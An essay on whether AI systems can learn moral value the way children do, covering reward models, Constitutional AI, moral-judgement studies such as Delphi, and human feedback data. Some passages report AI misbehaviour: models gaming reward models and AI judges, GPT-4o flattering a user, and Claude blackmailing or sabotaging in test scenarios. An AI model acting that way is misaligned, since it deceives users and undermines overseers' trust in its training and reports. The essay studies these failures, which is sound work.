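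Hume was writing about art, but we could look for qualified judges of injustice in the same way. We can check some of their qualifications, such as whether they have seen many similar cases or stand to gain from the verdict, without first settling what is unjust. However, we have no independent evidence that they noticed something real, like the key found at the bottom of the barrel in Hume's wine-tasting story. If all the practised judges in a town share a prejudice, their agreement will look just like agreement among good judges.

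John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), holds that a good upbringing opens our eyes to reasons that were there all along. If a toddler drops his ice cream by accident, a well-brought-up onlooker sees the accident *as* a reason not to punish him. Someone without that upbringing could know the same fact and not see why it matters, and McDowell doubts that an argument from neutral premises could always show him. But Huck Finn's upbringing also seemed to open his eyes to a reason, because it led him to see helping a slave escape as wicked. McDowell's answer is that we can criticise any part of our moral outlook by relying on the rest of it, like sailors who repair their ship at sea. Huck could have relied on his friendship with Jim to question what he had been taught about slavery, though nobody had taught him that the friendship was the better guide.

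### How a reward model learns from people's choices

Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's choices between answers how to score new ones. Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether he was too harsh in punishing his toddler for dropping an ice cream. Answer A points out that the boy couldn't help it and suggests making up with him. Answer B tells the father he is a wonderful parent. A person reads both and picks the one she prefers.

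Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to learn from such choices. Developers take a language model and add a small component that turns its internal activity at the end of an answer into a single number, the score *s*. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

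If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that the person chooses A is about 82%. Training compares this prediction with her actual choice by calculating the *loss*, a measure of error equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. The loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, if she chose A, and −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, if she chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss over many thousands of choices, so choices that were given a low probability change it most.

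Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, and the better of two terrible answers still gets the higher score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of an answer's quality. A reward model of this kind may predict which of two punishments people would call worse without showing whether either is unjust.

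The scores also hide disagreement. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, whether everyone found the choice difficult or 60 people were certain about A and 40 about B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled choices do not reveal a neutral human preference, because the result depends on whom the developers ask and how they combine the answers. Hume would have chosen his judges for their practice and fairness.

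### From scores to behaviour, and from principles to scores

Once the reward model is ready, it replaces the human raters. The chatbot answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually lower the score further as the chatbot moves away from how it wrote before this training, because otherwise it may drift into nonsense that happens to score well.

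In training from written principles, an AI makes choices that people would otherwise make. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model first criticises its own answers in light of principles such as truthfulness and rewrites them. Developers then train it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model in the usual way. According to Lambert, a human choice costs a dollar or more, and an AI's choice costs less than a cent. He describes human choices as noisy but not very biased, and AI choices as consistent but more biased, so an AI's mistakes are more likely to be in the same direction.

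In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution setting out its current principles for its Claude models. The earlier version was a list of separate principles. The new one also explains Anthropic's reasons, because the company thinks a model that understands them will judge unfamiliar situations better. Claude produces much of the training material based on the constitution, including conversations and rankings of possible answers.

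### Comparing the pupil and the model

A child gets correction from many sources. Her parents scold her, her friends stop playing with her, and the boy she pushed cries. Sometimes things turn out badly, which is the kind of feedback Railton thinks trains our feelings. A reward model gets correction only from the choices in its data, and the chatbot it trains gets correction from that model's scores. If people tend to prefer being told they are wonderful parents, nothing else in this process will teach the chatbot that the flattery was a mistake. With written principles, correction comes from the document and from the model that applies it, and people can revise both.

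A grown-up child can also decide that her parents were too harsh. A reward model cannot make this criticism. If it scores the honest answer higher and the person picks the flattering one, the loss is 1.70, and training shifts the model's scores toward the person's choice. A model with written principles can object when its teachers ask for an answer that breaks their own rule about honesty. Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude to comment on the constitution, and writes in it that it wants Claude to "ideally agree" with its reasoning. But for now Anthropic ranks not undermining human oversight above ethics, since a model's values may have flaws that the model doesn't notice. This precaution is reasonable, but it means that a model with better judgement than its teachers could argue with them but should not stop them from retraining it.

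Habituation succeeds only if the child comes to care about fairness, but a reward model can predict what people will choose without caring about anything. The case is less clear for the chatbot, because training changes what it tends to choose. Sofroniew and colleagues found that training made unsafe activities less attractive to Claude. We could call this a change in what Claude cares about if the new preferences lasted and guided its choices when nobody was checking.

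### When high scores stop meaning good answers

The pupil and the model must also handle cases their teachers never showed them. Developers test reward models by counting how often they rank the better answer first. *RewardBench 2* (Smith, Hajishirzi and Lambert, 2025) presents such a test, built from new questions written by people. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. The new test is deliberately harder, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop. Scores on it do correlate with how useful the reward models are in practice.

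Even an accurate reward model can fail once another model starts to optimise against it. We can see why from a formula that *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, uses to predict which outcomes training will amplify. If training with the penalty runs to its end, then for each possible answer

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a kind of flattery that fools the reward model into scoring it 7 points too high, and that all the other answers have equal scores. With λ = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of the flattering answers by about 1,100, and they grow from 0.1% of all answers to about 52%. With λ = 2, they grow only to about 3%, but the chatbot also learns less from the scores that were right. A test on ordinary answers would hardly ever include the flattery, so the reward model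 could look almost perfect before training began.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure with a different kind of reward. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a weaker AI judge to score each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge not used in training graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. At first, both judges' grades rose. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's grade then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while the weaker judge's grade climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's grade fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias in its grading could not make its grades fall while the weaker judge's rose.

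The models seem to have learned templates, such as a tidy bulleted summary that satisfies "well-organized" whatever the answer's content. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping a random part of the list of criteria at each step, so that no single trick always worked. On science questions, this raised the largest model's average late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, though its grade still fell 16 points from its peak.

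Lambert thinks developers can reduce this problem but never remove it, because the score only stands in for what people want. One of his examples is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this incredibly powerful. Lambert suggests that such behaviour can come from training data that favours supportive answers over accurate ones.

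### Approval or understanding

One could say that all this makes a model much like a child. Aristotle's rudders are rewards and punishments, and the boy in the paradigm scenario learns what anger is for from his mother's reaction. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares training from human feedback to conditioning a mouse in a maze, but a critic could say the same of a strict nursery. Children also learn to game their teachers, like the pupil who finds out that long essays get good marks. On this view, a child differs from a model only in degree, in that she has more teachers, longer training and many more ways to find out that she was wrong.

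The opposing view is that an educated person grasps *why* an act is unjust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* rejects the common picture of Aristotelian virtue as mindless routine. It explains *hexis*, Aristotle's word for a virtue, as an active condition that a person has to keep up. An onlooker educated this way has what Brady calls understanding. She can say that the accident matters because the boy couldn't help it, and she would still think so if everyone around her stopped approving.

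A score does not show whether the reward model has any such grasp. The model may have given answer A its 2.0 because the answer mentions that the boy couldn't help it, or because its tone is warm. Researchers could test this by rewriting the answer, for example with the same warm tone but a bad reason. If the score stayed at 2.0, the original reason had not affected it.

An experiment at Anthropic gives some evidence that training examples reduce an AI's misconduct more when they include ethical reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It gave in 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. Choosing the examples by the scores of Anthropic's own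 reward model worked even worse, apparently because those scores were unreliable in such unfamiliar situations. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model improved as much as it had with a much larger set of examples in which the assistant itself faced temptation. We hope children learn from stories about other people in the same way. The gain depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

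These results favour the view that the difference is one of degree. Once the examples included reasons, ordinary training brought the model closer to what we expect of an educated person. But the results do not show that the model grasps those reasons. An explanation gives more information about which features of a situation matter than a bare refusal does, so the model could improve without understanding it, just as a student who memorises worked solutions will do better in an exam than one who memorises only the answers, even if she doesn't understand the solutions. A stricter test would teach the model a principle with a bad argument for it and see whether it rejected the argument but kept the principle.

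### Functional emotion without character

Marzieh Zare's paper *Functional Emotion Without Character* (September 2026) argues that language models differ from human pupils in lacking character. It accepts that models have functional emotions and that training from feedback changes their inner dispositions, as habituation changes a pupil's. Aristotle distinguishes a virtuous person from one who does the right thing while wanting to do otherwise. The two may act identically, so we can't tell them apart by testing their behavior. Similarly, a model may refuse to help with fraud because it has a stable aversion to fraud, or because the request resembles those it was rewarded for refusing.

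The paper sets three conditions for character:

1. Something must be at stake for the system itself, such as a resource it needs to keep working.
2. Its emotional episodes must add up to a history that changes how it responds later.
3. It must have a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values.

Gratitude shows why history matters. A model can write a warm thank-you note because the concept of gratitude is active while it writes, but a grateful person also remembers the favour for years and feels bound to return it. For a model to be grateful in this way, the favour would have to affect how it responds even without a record to read. Saving the conversation in a file would not be enough, because the model would then only be reading about the favour.

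One result from Anthropic suggests that current models fall short of the third condition. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the constitution, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Their answers about Claude reflected the constitution's values more fully than their answers about themselves.

The paper also proposes a test for stable dispositions. Researchers would push a model's internal state away from its usual response for a sustained period, then stop. They would see whether the model recovers in new situations that do not repeat the original instructions, and compare it with a model that behaves equally well in ordinary tests but only because of its instructions. If both recovered equally well, the test would fail to distinguish a disposition from compliance. Recovery would not show that the disposition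 is good, since a cruel disposition can be as stable as a kind one.

The second condition may be too strong. People with severe amnesia cannot form new memories of what happens to them, yet their families often find them as kind or as stubborn as before. The paper could reply that their characters formed while they still had their memories. But training also shapes a language model in lasting ways, though the model cannot remember it, just as early childhood shapes all of us.

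A system might also detect injustice without having a character. The paper separates reading a situation correctly from being disposed to act well on that reading, and treats both as parts of practical wisdom. A con artist can be very good at noticing who is lonely. McDowell would say that the con artist doesn't see loneliness as a reason to be kind, and so misses what a decent person sees. But he still finds lonely people, and a system that found injustices as reliably would be useful to people who cared about injustice. It would need something more like character before they could trust it to keep reporting injustices when its training had rewarded it for staying quiet.

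## What an AI can learn of value from human emotional reactions

An AI that feels nothing could still learn about injustice from people who feel indignant. People leave a huge record of their reactions online, in angry comments, disappointed reviews and advice to strangers. A system that learned from this record would have *derivative access* to value, meaning access through people's responses rather than its own.

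Suppose 50 people watch a video of the father punishing his toddler, and 45 of them report feeling indignant. On the *testimony* model, the AI treats their reactions as reports that the punishment is unjust and believes them, as you might believe a friend who was there. On the *measurement* model, the AI uses many such reactions to learn which features of a situation make people indignant, such as the child being unable to help what he did. It can then assess a punishment that nobody has reacted to.

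In experiments in the 1920s, fewer than twenty people adjusted mixtures of coloured light until they matched a test colour. Their matches became the basis of an international standard for measuring colour in 1931. An instrument that cannot see can use this standard to give the colour of a paint that nobody has looked at.

Testimony misleads the AI if the witnesses are lying or mistaken. Measuring people's reactions can also mislead it if they react to the wrong features. If they get angrier when the father is large and loud, the AI will learn that size and volume matter. This is a smaller problem for colour, since a paint that looks red to nearly everyone in daylight is red. But an act can be unjust even if nobody minds it, and an instrument that predicted indignation perfectly would not detect the injustice.

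### Colour without sight

People blind from birth have only derivative access to colour, so their knowledge of it suggests how much such access can provide. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (US National Eye Institute, 2021). This contradicts an idea encouraged by John Locke's writings, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would lack any deeper understanding of colour. Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than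 sighted people did.

Blind people's knowledge of colour and size has gaps too. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged that bears are larger than cows. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) reports that blind people also differ more from one another in how they group colours than sighted people do, apparently because they have heard people use colour words in different ways.

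People rarely state obvious facts, such as that bears are larger than cows. An AI that learned about value from what people write could likewise miss what they leave unsaid. It would find plenty of anger about theft, but perhaps very little about the small humiliations that anyone who has suffered one would recognise.

Blind people's knowledge of banana colour goes beyond testimony, since they can judge whether two bananas are likely to match without being told about each pair. They combine what they have heard with what they know about how fruit grows. But they can touch and taste a banana, as *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) points out, and a language model can't. They also have feelings, so their success with colour does not show how well a system without feelings would understand indignation.

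### Colour in language models

Language models can reproduce many human judgements about colour. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT models rated the similarity of pairs of colours from 0 to 1, after reading three examples of people's ratings. The models were given the colours as hex codes, which specify how much red, green and blue a screen should display. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. When the researchers used GPT-4's ratings to place similar colours close together on a map, the colours formed the familiar colour wheel.

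GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but it improved on earlier models about as much for musical pitch as for colour, so the images probably don't explain its success. It was less accurate at naming colours. When people and GPT-4 named 330 colours, "turquoise" was the most common name for 15 of them among people and for 46 with GPT-4.

This is closer to measurement than to testimony, because the model receives a reading of each colour and applies what it has learned to new pairs. But engineers designed these codes around human colour vision, so each reading already contains the information that matters. Nobody has a comparable code for how much desert, intention and harm a punishment involves.

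*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compares telling a vision-language model how a person sees with altering the model's input to match. The researchers used a test in which people put 15 coloured caps in order of hue, and each type of colour blindness leads to characteristic mistakes. When told to answer as someone with red-blindness, the models made the right kind of mistake in only 2 and 7 of 20 trials, and usually made the mistakes typical of green-blindness instead. When the researchers dropped the description and changed the colours to look as they would to a colour-blind person, the models scored between 54 and 59 out of 60 across three types of colour blindness.

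This suggests that an AI may predict a group's indignation badly if it has only a general description of what the group cares about. It would also need to detect the details that the group's members respond to.

### Learning from viewers' feelings

Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, collected emotional reactions to 61,046 short videos. They removed the sound and paid about 13 online workers per video to say which of 27 emotions it evoked most strongly and how intense each emotion was. They trained several video models on 50,000 of the videos and tested them on the rest. The best model's top guess was among the viewers' three strongest emotions 68.9% of the time. Always guessing amusement, the most common reaction, would have scored 35.7%.

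The researchers also asked workers which of two videos was more pleasant, and kept only the pairs on which at least eight out of nine agreed. The best model matched the workers on 86.7% of these pairs. Joy alone predicted the more pleasant video 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, but all 27 emotions together predicted it 89.6% of the time.

These models learn to predict people's reactions, and nothing in their training checks whether those reactions are fitting. If viewers laugh at a boy falling off his bike, a prediction of amusement is accurate even if laughing is cruel. Pleasantness also differs from moral value, since a rescue from a burning house may be less pleasant to watch than a clever theft.

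### Delphi, from 2021 to 2025

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, learned from people's verdicts instead of their feelings. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its training data contained 1.7 million examples of judgements about everyday situations, which the researchers took from existing datasets that paid online workers had labelled. Users typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save your child is okay, and killing one to please your child is wrong.

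According to the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, visitors to the website soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers from Delphi, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on your children's Christmas presents as acceptable, but not $15 billion. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that the training data mixed moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi's answer about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is medical advice, and its answer about Mormons drinking coffee reflected a religious rule.

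In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi matched crowd workers' verdicts on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on verdicts from the same datasets. The result shows that a system can learn to predict a crowd's verdicts, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

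Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which made 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements, and about 6% of those about social class or wealth. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people "should have" each right, Delphi rejected only 0.2%. It may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, in which poor people often can't exercise their rights.

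### How closely current models match people

General-purpose models now match people's moral verdicts without Delphi's special training. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to people and to models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. These three models agreed with the majority of human raters on 88% to 89% of cases, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

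People and models agreed less about their reasons. When they judged an act wrong in the everyday cases, they also picked the principles it violated from a list of ten that included not causing harm and keeping promises. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical choices, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. The overlap between a person and a model was only modestly lower than between two people, who also disagree a lot about reasons. But the leading models' choices were much more alike than people's, so asking three of these models gives less independent answers than asking three people.

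Models also do worse when people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with Reddit users on 1,618 real dilemmas, such as whether someone was wrong to refuse to pay for a brother's degree. The models' judgments were close to the users' when at least 90% of users agreed. In the most divisive cases, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the users' share by about 34 percentage points. Where people were split, the models often repeated one verdict, usually "acceptable". The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people.

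Averages can hide further differences. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models rank wrongs roughly as people do, but on average judge disloyalty and disobedience less severely and unfairness more severely. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models with 132 people on 20 scenarios and found that a model can match people's basic verdicts but keep its own when a new detail changes theirs. A system that had learned which features matter to people should be good at adjusting its verdicts to such details.

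Some differences come from the wording of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for letting harm happen over causing it by acting, than the people did. In dilemmas about helping others, such as 404 Media's example of someone who hates a job that helps a lot of people, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. Models also chose it about half the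 time when it required action, but more often when it did not.

The models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could depend on whether someone asked "Should I quit?" or "Should I stay?" According to PsyPost, the models showed both biases again on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, but people showed neither. Cheung and colleagues think the biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If so, an AI can make moral errors that were not in the human reactions it learned from.

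### How people rate a model's moral advice

Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of people. GPT-4o's advice also got better ratings than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a similar comparison using 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release. Their 187 participants included MBA students and a small expert panel of scholars and clergy. When participants did not know who had written the advice, they rated GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful, and chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time when they saw both. The panel chose it 55.5% of the time, but was too small to rule out chance.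 In a separate experiment, about 73% of people who had not yet seen any advice said they would prefer a human adviser.

Good writing may explain some of this success, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier study. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. But they asked which advice was more *useful*, and people can find advice useful because it agrees with them. Raters who share a prejudice with the model may score its advice highly for repeating that prejudice.

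### What pooling can and cannot remove

A single person's reaction is noisy, because she may be tired or have misread the story. Pooling many reactions removes much of this noise. Suppose 101 people independently judge whether an act is wrong, and each is right with probability *p*. The chance that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 101. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a bias they all share makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

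A real dataset would probably contain both kinds of case. Suppose the same people judge 1,000 acts, and their shared bias affects their judgments of 100 of those acts.

| | One person is right about | The majority is right about |
|---|---|---|
| 900 acts the bias does not affect | 540 | 881 |
| 100 acts the bias affects | 40 | 2 |
| All 1,000 acts | 580 (58%) | 883 (88%) |

Pooling raises overall accuracy from 58% to 88% by removing noise, but it also makes shared errors more consistent. For the 100 acts that the bias affects, it replaces a verdict that is right 40% of the time with one that is almost always wrong. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss this.

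Keeping the full spread of reactions, as Mazeika and colleagues did, helps because a system can then tell when people disagree. But here reactions typically split about 60 to 40 in both kinds of case, so the spread does not show whether the majority or the minority is right.

### Whether testimony can give understanding

Even when people's reactions are accurate, an AI that relies on them may not understand why something is right or wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but not moral understanding. In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, but a trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong and she believes it without further thought. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But to understand why, Eleanor would need to be able to explain the reasons in her own words and use them to judge similar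 cases. If her friend did not mention leather shoes, Eleanor may have no idea what to think about them.

One reply is that the friend can pass on her reasons too. If she explains how animals suffer on farms, Eleanor can work out for herself what this means for leather. Hills can answer that Eleanor then understands because she has thought about it, not because she took her friend's word for it. That seems right, but it also means that testimony can supply nearly everything Eleanor needs to understand.

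Another philosopher, Paulina Sliwa, defends relying on moral advice even when we lack such understanding. If you stand to gain from a decision, you may have good reason to trust a fair-minded friend's judgement over your own. Knowledge might also be enough for an AI in familiar cases, but the AI would need understanding to deal with unfamiliar ones and to notice when its teachers were wrong.

On the testimony model, an AI that knows only that 45 out of 50 viewers were indignant is in Eleanor's position. On the measurement model, the AI comes closer to understanding because it can judge new cases, as Delphi could with the bear. None of the abilities Hills describes obviously requires feeling. But an AI can predict people's verdicts without grasping their reasons, just as one can predict laughter without being amused in Döring's example.

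### Correcting the people it learned from

An AI could use its factual knowledge to correct some human reactions. If a nineteenth-century reader condemns masturbation because Dr Clarke has told him it is deadlier than plague, an AI with some medical knowledge can discount his indignation. It could also check whether people's reactions are consistent, for example by comparing what they say about the same behaviour in an immigrant mother and a local one.

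Delphi's developers tried two other methods, drawing on an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for the patterns behind people's moral judgements. He later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgements when the two conflict, a method known as *reflective equilibrium*.

To improve Delphi, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 questions that visitors had asked it, many about race or gender. They paid workers to correct Delphi's mistakes and added the results to its training. The share of human rights statements that the model rejected fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. But the corrections again came from a crowd, so a prejudice that nearly everyone in the crowd shared could remain.

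The developers also built a version that combined Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A program looked for contradictions among the verdicts and rules, then selected the answer that best resolved them. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on hostile questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones. The rules allowed the system to correct verdicts using something other than the crowd's judgments, but the developers had to decide which rules to trust.

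These methods can fail when an error affects people's principles as well as their reactions. An AI that had learned from the white adults in Huck Finn's town would predict that helping Jim escape is wicked. It might notice that the same adults would be furious if someone sold a free man's children, and ask why they did not mind when it happened to Jim. But they would answer that Jim was a slave, and the AI could not learn from their reactions that this made no moral difference. It could have learned this from the reactions of enslaved people, if anyone had recorded them.

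### Whose reactions get recorded

Fewer than twenty people were enough to calibrate colour instruments, because most people's eyes work similarly. Indignation varies much more between people. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi's training data came mainly from educated white Americans. One result is that Delphi labelled eating with your left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

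Developers could choose experts instead of a crowd. An early system called MedEthEx learned to predict a single medical ethicist's judgments about how doctors should act in various situations. But *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed one definite answer for each case. A vote would have produced an answer but discarded the minority's view, which may be the only one based on experience of the wrong.

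Records of emotional reactions often leave out the people an act affects. Mazeika and colleagues asked viewers how the videos made them feel, but did not ask the people in the videos how they felt about being watched or laughed at. Toddlers and animals can't fill in a questionnaire about being punished. Developers who wanted to record reactions to harsh punishment could at least ask adults who had been punished that way as children. They should keep those answers separate from the onlookers', because averaging the two would hide any difference.
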